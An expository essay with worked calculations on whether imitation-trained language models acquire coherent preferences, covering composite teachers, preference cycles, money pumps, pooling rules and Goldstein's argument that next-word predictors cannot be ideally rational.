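# Whether imitation objectives exert any pressure toward coherent preferences

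## Imitation, composite teachers and coherent preferences

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers first train the model by imitation. They take text from some source, the teacher, and adjust the model, the student, until its predictions fit that text closely. An imitation objective is a training goal that scores the student only on this fit.

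Language models make choices when users ask them which of two drafts reads better or which of two jobs to take, and when software agents built on them decide what to buy or delete. These choices may fit a single ranking of the options, or they may contradict one another. Decision theorists have long argued for keeping preferences consistent because a trader can exploit contradictions to take someone's money. Imitation training has no trader to exploit the student model when its answers conflict. Whether this training can still push a model toward consistent preferences is therefore disputed, especially when the teacher is a mixture of people or models with different preferences.

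### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains the training step with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The model receives the first four words and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary (32,000 in Patel's example). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The next word in the sentence is "jumps", so training adjusts the model to give "jumps" a higher probability. The model then receives the first five words with "over" as the target, and so on to the end of the text.

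Training works by reducing a number, the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next. A student that spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens would incur a loss of 10.37 on "jumps". With a probability of one half the loss would be 0.69, and with certainty it would be zero. The loss for a text is the sum over its tokens, and the loss for the training set is the average over its texts:

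loss = average over texts of [ −Σ log q(next token | tokens before it) ]

Here q is the student's probability. Every term concerns one position in one text.

Teachers rarely continue the same words in the same way every time. Suppose a teacher, asked to pick a drink, answers "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. Over many such answers the student's average loss is the cross-entropy,

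H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

where p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and q(y) is the student's. A student that puts 0.9 on tea has a loss of 0.76. One that puts 0.5 on tea has a loss of 0.69. At 0.7 the loss is 0.61, and no student can do better. That last 0.61 is the teacher's own unpredictability, its entropy. Whatever the student adds by misjudging the odds is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. So the best imitator does not settle on the teacher's favourite drink; it reproduces the split.

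A model trained only this way, on a very large body of text, is a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with more imitation, this time of chosen answers to questions. As Patel points out, the loss is the same as before, but the set of texts is smaller and better. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

The teacher can also be another model, and the student can then learn from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, not only its final answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled only "cat". The teacher assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, and from these probabilities the student learns that this cat looks rather like a fox.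 With language models, the usual procedure compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at every token, which breaks the imitation of a long answer into a sum of one-step matching problems.

### Composite teachers

A composite is a teacher made of several sources with different preferences. One kind is an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting values, averaged their predictions and distilled the average into one student. A single model trained in the ordinary way labelled 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly. The ensemble reached 61.1% and the student 60.8%, so the student kept most of the ensemble's improvement at a tenth of its size.

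They mention two ways to take the average, and the choice will matter later. If one teacher gives tea a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, probability averaging gives 0.7. Logit averaging takes the mean of the log-odds instead. The teachers' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the averaged log-odds correspond to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for each option and rescaling the results to sum to one. Logit averaging gives more weight to a teacher that is nearly certain.

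The speech models differed about sounds and hardly at all in their preferences. Newer composite teachers come closer to combining different preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model family, describes separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and a single student that learns to match them. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, did the same with six specialists, and their student recovered 97.0% of the average gain that the specialists had made over their common starting point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts that differ in aim as well as subject, one specialising in reasoning and agentic tasks and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour.

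These pipelines mostly use the type of task to choose which expert supervises the student, rather than averaging the experts, so two experts seldom supervise the same answer. If the experts have conflicting preferences, the student's preferences will tend to differ between tasks. It might favor one expert's preferences when it runs code and another's when it gives advice.

The other kind of composite teacher is a body of text by many authors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, model it as a set of experts, one of whom, picked at random, answers each question. With unlimited data, a student that minimises cross-entropy learns exactly the average of the experts' probabilities. They trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, keeping only games by players up to a given rating. A model trained on players rated no higher than 1000 played at about 1500, but only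 at a very low temperature. (Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its more probable moves; near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one.) Low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which cancels out individual players' blunders. But majority votes can produce circular preferences even when every voter's preferences are consistent, as the arithmetic in the next section shows.

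Real text also contains clues about its author, and a good predictor uses them. A letter to a gardening magazine and a thread among currency traders are likely to continue differently, so the relevant average is over the people who might have written that particular text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* builds on this idea, which it does not claim as original. It treats a language model as simulating characters, and the AI assistant that users talk to as one of those characters.

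### Preferences, money pumps and Dutch books

Preferring A to B means considering A more desirable or more worth choosing, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines it. Researchers usually have to infer a language model's preferences from its answers. If the model gives A the higher probability when asked to choose, they count it as preferring A in that context.

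Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, they rank one above the other or rank the two equally. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) breaks transitivity. A utility function assigns each option a number so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. A cycle rules it out because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

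Completeness is hard to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that equating preference with choice guarantees completeness, because a chooser has to pick something. Similarly, a test that forces a model to answer "A" or "B" will always produce an apparent preference, even when the model has none.

The independence axiom says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds. Together with completeness, transitivity and a technical condition called continuity, it implies that you rank lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A random utility model describes choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, so the chooser sometimes picks the option with the lower score. If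 the noise has the same distribution for every option, the majority of choices will still follow the ranking by score.

"Coherent" can mean several things, from having no cyclic preferences to fully maximizing expected utility, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version with a dean and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer C to A because it pays a lot more. You prefer B to C, and A to B, because the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary. You start with A.

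1. The dean offers C in exchange for A, for a bribe of $20. You pay.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for C, for another $20. You pay.
3. The dean offers A in exchange for B, for another $20. You pay.

You wanted to take every step, but you now hold the contract you started with and are $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the argument works only if options can be combined with money and each preferred swap is always worth some small payment, whatever happened earlier. One objection is that an agent could look ahead, see where the three offers lead and refuse. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the simple version and constructs others that work against agents with foresight, but every version requires someone to make the offers.

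A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs in the way a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement S and its opposite, not-S, each to degree 0.51, and so will pay $0.51 for a bet on either one that returns $1 if it wins.

| Bet | Price | Return if S is true | Return if S is false |
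|---|---|---|---|
| On S | $0.51 | $1 | $0 |
| On not-S | $0.51 | $0 | $1 |

The two bets cost $1.02 and return $1 whatever happens. The general theorem is that if betting odds violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" when they allow no such set of bets. The encyclopedia's main entry on Dutch Book arguments stresses that incoherence leads to a sure loss only if somebody places the bets and settles them.

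A language model can be open to a Dutch book even though the softmax makes its probabilities sum to one, because the softmax only constrains the next token in a single context. For example, a model can answer "Will it rain?" with 0.51 on yes and 0.49 on no, and in a separate conversation answer "Will it stay dry?" with the same numbers. Each pair of probabilities sums to one, but together they give rain and dry weather 0.51 each, which are the two bets in the table. The model's answers can therefore be coherent within a context (in one conversation) but not across contexts (in separate conversations). The same goes for preferences, since a model could choose A over B, B over C and C over A in three unrelated conversations.

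### What reinforcement learning scores instead

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a reward function gives the answer a score r(x, y), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a reward of 1 or 0. The formula doesn't need to include a teacher's answer. Training favors answers that earn the reward, even if they are unlike anything in the training text, over faithful copies of human mistakes. If the task were to trade, and the reward were the money left at the end, trading in a circle back to the goods the model started with could lower the score.

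The line between imitation and reinforcement learning is not sharp. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy as reinforcement learning with one-step episodes, in which only the token that actually came next earns a reward. In the new multi-teacher pipelines, the student writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and the teachers then assess them token by token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned this way from seven specialists, with all grading by the task environment switched off, so that the supervision came only from the teachers' probabilities. This still counts as imitation in the sense used here, because the student's score depends on agreement with a teacher and not on what its answers achieve.

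### The question

Does any term of an imitation loss fall when the student's preferences become more consistent, other things equal?

"Other things equal" refers mainly to how well the student predicts the teacher. Suppose two students make equally large errors in predicting how a teacher will choose among the dean's three contracts, but the first student's predicted choices still form a ranking while the second's form a cycle. If some part of the loss is lower for the first student because it has a ranking, then imitation exerts direct pressure toward coherence. Otherwise, any consistency must come from another source, such as the teacher, the limits of the student's memory and data, or later training.

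An imitator can be coherent even if its training objective exerts no pressure toward coherence. A student that copies a consistent teacher well will give consistent answers because the teacher does, while one that copies a composite teacher may or may not, depending on how the composite's members disagree. Finding a single ranking behind a trained model's choices therefore does not show whether the imitation objective pushed it toward coherence. A student that was more consistent than its teacher would be better evidence of such pressure.

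## The case that imitation exerts no pressure

The argument that imitation exerts no pressure toward coherence rests mostly on the algebra of the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the teacher's unpredictability and the student's error in copying the teacher. Making the student's preferences more coherent does not by itself reduce either term. A student that exactly copies a teacher with contradictory preferences therefore reaches the lowest loss possible with that teacher.

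The general theorems below are standard. The worked examples with a few teachers and students are original calculations, except where a source is named.

### What the loss contains

Take one prompt, with p(y) for the teacher's probability of answer y and q(y) for the student's. Since log q equals log p minus log(p/q), the cross-entropy splits in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

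H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which is the student's own error. For the student that put 0.9 on tea, the loss of 0.76 is 0.61 of entropy plus 0.15 of divergence.

The divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, and equals it only when z is 1. Setting z = q/p, multiplying by p and summing gives Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p). The right-hand side is at most zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one, and the left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed. So the lowest possible loss is the teacher's entropy, and only an exact copy of the teacher reaches it.

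*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering small changes to a student that copies its teacher exactly. If a little probability moves from one answer to another, the loss does not change to first order, because one answer gains what the other loses, but it rises to second order. The gradient at an exact copy is therefore zero in every direction, however incoherent the teacher's preferences are, so the loss does not push the student toward more coherent ones.

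*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) both prove that the identity also holds for whole texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) breaks the divergence between whole documents into a sum of next-token divergences, one for each position, averaged over the teacher's text. A student that matches the teacher's next-token distribution at every position therefore produces whole documents, including their contradictions, with the same frequencies as the teacher.

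### No term compares two prompts

Grouped by prompt, the loss over a whole training set is

loss = Σ w(x) × [ H(p given x) + KL(p given x ‖ q given x) ]

where x runs over prompts (every stretch of text that the student has to continue) and w(x) is how often x occurs in the data. As *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out, cross-entropy contains no notion of distance between tokens, so a near-synonym of the right word counts as no better than any other wrong word.

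A preference cycle needs three prompts. "A" is a good answer to "A or B?", "B" to "B or C?" and "C" to "C or A?", but together the three answers form a cycle. A loss would need a term containing all three answers to penalise that cycle.

Such a term is easy to write down. Let L(A,B) be the student's log-odds for choosing A over B, and define L(B,C) and L(C,A) likewise. If the student had one score for each option, and its log-odds were differences between scores, the three would add up to zero. A developer could therefore add the penalty

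[ L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) ]²

to the training loss. Multiplied out, it contains products such as L(A,B) × L(B,C), which tie the answer to one prompt to the answer to another. That would be direct pressure toward coherence. Cross-entropy has no such products.

Two students imitate a teacher that flips a fair coin to choose between each pair of options. The first student chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.6 each, which is a faint ranking. The second chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each, which is a faint cycle. Both are off by 0.1 on every pair and have the same loss of 0.714 per question, against a minimum of 0.693, so the loss does not favor the ranking over the cycle.

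The loss is a sum of separate copying errors, but the same parameters produce the answers to all the prompts, so learning one answer can disturb another. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly might do best by storing a single ranking. That would be an effect of the student's size rather than of the loss.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the goal of predicting a probable next token does not require a model to answer moral questions by weighing the values at stake.

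### Three teachers and a cycle

So far the loss looks indifferent to coherence. With the right composite teacher it is worse than indifferent.

Suppose three teachers each have a strict ranking of three options. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each teacher's preferences are coherent. A teacher picked at random answers each question.

| Question | First teacher | Second teacher | Third teacher | Average |
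|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B? | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| B over C? | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| C over A? | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

The composite prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with teachers in place of voters. An exact copy has the same cycle, and its loss is the entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 split, which is 0.637 nats per question. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.)

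Now require the student to have a single ranking with noise. The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and sets

probability of choosing A over B = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and a and b are the two scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it as a random utility model with a particular bell-shaped noise, the Gumbel distribution. Developers use it widely to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward function.

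What scores should the student pick? Call the three score differences d₁ = a − b, d₂ = b − c and d₃ = c − a. The loss on a question with difference d is −(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d). Because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) is just d, this equals

−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ] − d/6

The d/6 terms sum to zero over the three questions because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is zero. The rest of the loss is smallest when every difference is zero, so the best Bradley–Terry student gives all three options the same score, answers every question 50–50, and has a loss of 0.693. Being limited to a single set of scores raises its loss by 0.057 nats per question. Over a hundred such questions, the exact copy therefore gives the teachers' answers a probability nearly 300 times as high as the coherent student does.

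The size of the penalty depends on what counts as coherent. Wasson and colleagues use two other definitions, neither of which involves scores. Their weak utility model is looser than Bradley–Terry and asks only that the choices on each pair agree with one ranking at least half the time. Their high certainty model is much stricter and raises that to nine times in ten. Here is the best student of each kind, trained on the same three teachers:

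| Student | A over B | B over C | C over A | Loss per question | Excess over exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0 |
| One ranking, at least half the time | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.655 | 0.019 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.057 |
| One ranking, at least nine times in ten | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.082 | 0.445 |

Any student with a single ranking has a higher cross-entropy loss than one that copies this composite, and the loss is much higher if the ranking is decisive. So training on this composite with cross-entropy pushes the student away from coherence.

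The composite's preferences form a cycle only if each teacher gives less than half of the answers. This is because the probability that it chooses A over B is one minus the second teacher's share, the other two comparisons work the same way, and a cycle requires all three probabilities to exceed one half. If the first teacher gives 60% of the answers, the composite has that teacher's ranking, A over B over C, with some noise. The algebra therefore shows that an imitator can be incoherent at the lowest possible loss, which is all that this position requires. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the stronger claim that next-word predictors must be incoherent.

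The cycle also depends on asking the questions in separate conversations. If all three are asked in one conversation and the same teacher answers throughout, the answer "A over B" leaves only the first and third teachers possible. "B over C" then leaves only the first, which prefers A to C, so an exact copy would choose A over C with certainty. The copy never completes the cycle within one conversation, because no single teacher does. Across three separate conversations, its sampled answers form a cycle one time in three (8/27 in one direction plus 1/27 in the other), and if it always gives its most probable answer they form a cycle every time. The student's coherence within a context and its incoherence across contexts both come from the data.

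### How strong a copied cycle can be

There is a limit to how circular an average of coherent teachers can get. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any strict ranking makes at most two of them true, because all three together would be a cycle. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of cases in which the count is one or two. So

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

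and if the three probabilities are equal, none can exceed 2/3. The three teachers above sit exactly at the limit. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* credits Usiskin with working out how large the majorities in such a cycle can be, and gives the same figure of 2/3 for three equally common rankings.

Wasson and colleagues write the condition as P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1, which is the same inequality with P(x over z) replaced by 1 − P(z over x). With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities exactly when the set satisfies these inequalities for every triple and the ordinary rules of probability. With six or more options, further conditions apply.

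*Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) recalls Block and Marschak's 1960 result that a chooser whose utilities vary at random from one occasion to the next, in any joint pattern, behaves exactly like a mixture of rankings. This class is broader than the random utility model with one fixed score per option and independent noise. The three-teacher composite belongs only to the broader class.

Whether choice probabilities could come from a mixture of coherent rankings is also independent of whether they fit a single coherent ranking, as two examples from Wasson and colleagues show. Probabilities of 0.6 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.4 for x over z could come from a mixture, but the majorities form a cycle, favoring x over y, y over z and z over x. If the probabilities are instead 1, 1 and 0.5, they fit a single ranking, but no mixture could produce them, because a population that unanimously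 puts x over y and y over z cannot be split on x and z.

Longer cycles can be much stronger. Suppose ten teachers rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting at a different point. Nine of the ten teachers then prefer each option to the next, so the composite has a ten-step cycle with probability 0.9 at every step. With n options, the probability at each step can reach (n − 1)/n.

The limit also assumes that the same mix of teachers answers all the questions, which internet text does not guarantee. If only people who rank A, B, C compare A with B, only people who rank B, C, A compare B with C, and only people who rank C, A, B compare C with A, an exact copy chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with certainty. The sum is then 3, although every author is coherent. A student can therefore exceed the limit of 2 while copying accurately, if different prompts lead it to imitate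 different authors.

### Probability averaging and logit averaging

So far the composite has averaged its teachers' probabilities. Averaging their logits gives a different result. Comparing the two methods requires teachers with some noise, because a teacher that is certain has infinite log-odds, and the average of positive and negative infinity is undefined.

If the three teachers keep their rankings but choose by the logistic formula above, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the cycle remains but is weaker. On "A or B?", the first and third teachers each have a score difference of 1 in favour of A, so each chooses A with probability 0.731. The second teacher has a difference of 2 in favour of B and chooses A with probability 0.119. The average probability of choosing A is 0.527. By symmetry, the average probability is the same for B over C and for C over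 A.

Averaging the log-odds gives (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0, which is a probability of one half. The other two pairs also average to zero, so the cycle disappears and the composite is indifferent among the three options.

The two methods disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. One teacher's difference of 2 should balance two teachers' differences of 1, and in log-odds it does. In probabilities, a difference of 1 moves a teacher 0.231 away from one half, while a difference of 2 moves it only 0.381, so the two mild preferences outweigh the strong one. The flattening matters more as the teachers become more decided:

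| Scores for first, second and third choice | Cycle under probability averaging | Under logit averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.593 | 0.500 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.662 | 0.500 |

Under probability averaging, the cycle is too small to show up at three decimal places when the teachers are nearly indifferent, but it approaches the limit of 2/3 when they have strong preferences.

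Logit averaging removes the cycle for any number of teachers of this kind, with any scores and any weights. Each teacher's log-odds for X over Y are its score for X minus its score for Y, so the averaged log-odds are the average score for X minus the average score for Y. The pooled teacher therefore has one score per option, which means it follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and produces a single ranking. If a teacher's own log-odds were cyclic, part of that cycle would remain in the average.

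A student trained on this pooled teacher with the same cross-entropy loss as before will be coherent, because pooling has already made the teacher's preferences coherent. If the developer had averaged the probabilities instead, the same loss would have reproduced the cycle just as faithfully.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) matches pooling rules to the situations in which they give the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several sources applies and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds is correct in other cases, for example when two reports repeat the same evidence. A text by an unidentified author is a case of the first kind, so ordinary pretraining on mixed text averages probabilities, the method that allows cycles.

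Developers who build an ensemble can choose either method. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling, and *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) treats them as points on a continuous family of averages, with the arithmetic mean at order 1 and the geometric mean at order 0. At order ½, the three teachers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 still produce a cycle, at 0.520. Developers may choose a method for its accuracy before they think about preferences. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined audio and video models and found that logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight.

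The choice can also be built into the loss. Cross-entropy measures the divergence from teacher to student. When a student writes its own answers and teachers assess them, developers often use the divergence from student to teacher instead, which averages log(q/p) over the student's answers. If several teachers assess the same answer, the student that minimises the average of these reversed divergences has the average of the teachers' logits. A student trained this way on the three noisy teachers would answer one half on every pair and have no cycle. This is the closest the algebra comes to an imitation loss that produces coherence. But the loss is still a sum over separate prompts, and the result still depends on each teacher having coherent scores.

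Averaging can also make choices look more orderly than they are. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models twelve sets of moral comparisons and averaged each model's choice probabilities across the sets. The averages fitted a single ranking for four of the models, although no model had fitted one in all twelve sets.

### Consequence-blindness

Incoherent preferences normally matter because acting on them can lead to losses. The professor who swaps contracts with the dean, for example, ends up $60 poorer. Could a language model learn from that kind of loss during pretraining?

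*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that pretraining on human text could not exert pressure toward coherent preferences because it is "consequence-blind", meaning that it does not reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The text already exists when training starts, and nothing the model predicts can alter it. The post distinguishes this from two other kinds of short-sightedness, which pretraining does not have. Training rewards a model for thinking ahead when that helps it predict the next word, as in a game of chess. Training also shapes the computations at earlier positions in a text partly to help predict much later words, because later positions can draw on those computations.

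A comment under the post gives a toy example. Each training text has two symbols to predict. If the first is 0, the second is always 0; if the first is 1, the second follows some complicated pattern. A model that could steer the text would benefit from choosing 0, because the second symbol would then be easy to predict. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally common as first symbols, and the model raises its probability for 0 from 0.5 to 0.9. Its average loss on the first symbol rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Its loss on the second stays the same, since in training the model receives the true first symbol from the text and not its own prediction, so the attempt to steer only increases its total loss.

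The same holds for the dean's offers. If a training text describes a professor who pays $20 for each of the three swaps, the student gets the lowest loss by predicting all three payments. The $60 the professor gives up is not part of that loss. If the text instead describes a shrewd professor who refuses, the student gets the lowest loss by predicting the refusal. The post makes a similar point that a consequence-blind predictor will still predict power-seeking behaviour when it simulates people who seek power. In the same way, it will predict coherent choices when it simulates coherent people.

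*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns consequence-blindness from an observation into a design rule. It proposes a system that estimates the probabilities of statements about the world, and requires that no part of the system's training reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about. This requirement covers the loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. In the formal version, shuffling future events that the prior probabilities treat alike must not change the training objective. The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which obeys the axioms of probability, so a perfect copy of it would have coherent beliefs, though here too the coherence comes from the target.

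The rule is stricter than current practice. A developer who trains several versions of a model by imitation and keeps the one that earns the most money as a trading agent has let consequences influence the result, even though every gradient came from cross-entropy. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the proposal with today's frontier models, whose training does reward downstream effects. Consequence-blindness is therefore a claim about pretraining, and we can infer little from it about a finished assistant.

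Even for pretraining, the claim weakens once the data include text written by language models, because the training text is then no longer independent of what models do. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that the independence assumption partly breaks down in this case, with unclear effects. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of a deployed predictor to enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

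If a student copies the three strict teachers exactly and writes text at its own probabilities, a second student that copies this text has the same cycle at 2/3 and is no more coherent than the first. If the first student instead writes at a temperature of one half, which squares the odds, its 2 to 1 preferences become 4 to 1. The second student then has a cycle at 0.8, and the three probabilities add up to 2.4, which exceeds the limit for any mixture of rankings. Another round at the same temperature raises each probability to 0.94, and the composite keeps getting less coherent with every generation sampled this way.

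People's choices about what to keep can also have the opposite effect, making a student's preferences more coherent. Suppose that half of the trading records online come from software agents that always rank A over B over C, and half from agents that always choose in a circle. A student that copies this mixture chooses A over C half the time. Then traders start to use the circular agents as money pumps, their owners shut most of them down, and the next collection of records contains only 10% circular choices. A student trained on the new records chooses A over C nine times in ten and has a clear ranking. Its training used the same cross-entropy objective as before, so the pressure toward coherence came from the market, which changed the data between the two training runs.

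## The case that next-word predictors must be incoherent

The example of the three teachers shows that a perfect imitator can have cyclic preferences. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any next-word predictor must have them. On this view, a system that chooses its words by their probability will state beliefs open to a Dutch book and make choices open to a money pump, and more data or computing power will not help. The claim covers chatbots as well as base models, because post-training changes the probabilities but not the way a model turns them into text.

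### Semantic coherence

The argument begins with an assumption in the model's favour, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. The model's probabilities for its answers must depend on what the questions mean and be consistent across questions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked "Is A true?", it must give "no" a probability of 0.4 when asked "Is A not true?". If A and B cannot both be true and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each, it must give "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked "Is A or B true?".

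Real models sometimes fall short of this. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Goldstein notes that it was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3, and assumes that an ideal model would not have it.

A model also needs a rule for turning probabilities into an answer. Greedy selection gives the most probable answer. Sampling draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, and chatbots usually use some version of it. With the numbers above, a greedy model denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", which is a contradiction. Goldstein concedes that some philosophers would tolerate this, since each answer is the best guess for its own question. Goldstein therefore turns to bets and choices, where inconsistency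 costs money.

### A sure loss of 40 dollars

Suppose the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are. A and B again exclude each other.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each of the three hypotheses obeys the axioms of probability. The first has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. The greedy model outputs the most probable answer to each question. All three hypotheses assign different probabilities to A, and likewise to B, so the model outputs the first hypothesis's answers, 30% for A and 40% for B. But the second and third hypotheses both assign 30% to "A or B", and together they have a probability of 0.6, so the model outputs 30% for "A or B", which is lower than its answer for B alone.

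A casino now asks the model to name the price at which it would either buy or sell a bet that pays $100. The model names $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B". The casino sells the model the first two bets and buys the third from it, which leaves the model $40 down. If A or B turns out true, the model collects $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another. If neither does, no more money changes hands, so the model loses $40 in every case.

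Goldstein points out that a person torn between the same three hypotheses would normally average them. The averages are 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. So the incoherence comes from reporting the most probable answer, where a coherent bettor would report the mean. A user could get the same averages from this particular model by sampling each question many times and averaging the replies.

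The example also requires a model that is divided among hypotheses. Goldstein's general condition requires the leading hypothesis to have a probability below one half, and the others to disagree with one another about A and about B but agree about "A or B". If the first hypothesis had a probability of 0.6, the greedy model would quote it every time and the casino could not guarantee a profit.

### A cycle at 0.6

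For preferences, Goldstein replaces the hypotheses with rankings of three actions. The model gives A, B, C a probability of 0.4, and gives B, C, A and C, A, B and C, B, A a probability of 0.2 each. Its answer to a question about two actions follows from the rankings that favour each one:

| Choice | Rankings in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A, B, C (0.4) and C, A, B (0.2) | 0.6 |
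| B over C | A, B, C (0.4) and B, C, A (0.2) | 0.6 |
| C over A | B, C, A (0.2), C, A, B (0.2) and C, B, A (0.2) | 0.6 |

A greedy model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a small amount for each swap. This is the cycle of the three teachers, with a fourth ranking added and somewhat smaller majorities.

The greedy cycle is better evidence of incoherence than the sampled one, because it shows which option the majority favours in each pair. Goldstein regards sampling as worse than greedy selection, because a sampling model can contradict itself on a single question. But three sampled answers in separate conversations form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and flipping a fair coin for every choice would produce one 25% of the time. Flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose among options one likes equally. Wasson and colleagues point out more generally that variable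 choices do not by themselves show irrationality, in people or in models. One first has to say what share of choices must favour an option before it counts as preferred.

### How much disagreement the argument needs

Goldstein overstates the case in claiming that a model that spreads its probability over "enough preference orderings" is guaranteed to have a greedy cycle somewhere. Suppose A, B and C are thermostat settings of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to A > B > C, 0.25 to B > A > C, 0.25 to B > C > A and 0.2 to C > B > A. These probabilities are more evenly spread than those in Goldstein's table, but B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.8 to 0.2, and A beats C by 0.55 to 0.45, so the greedy model has the ranking B > A > C.

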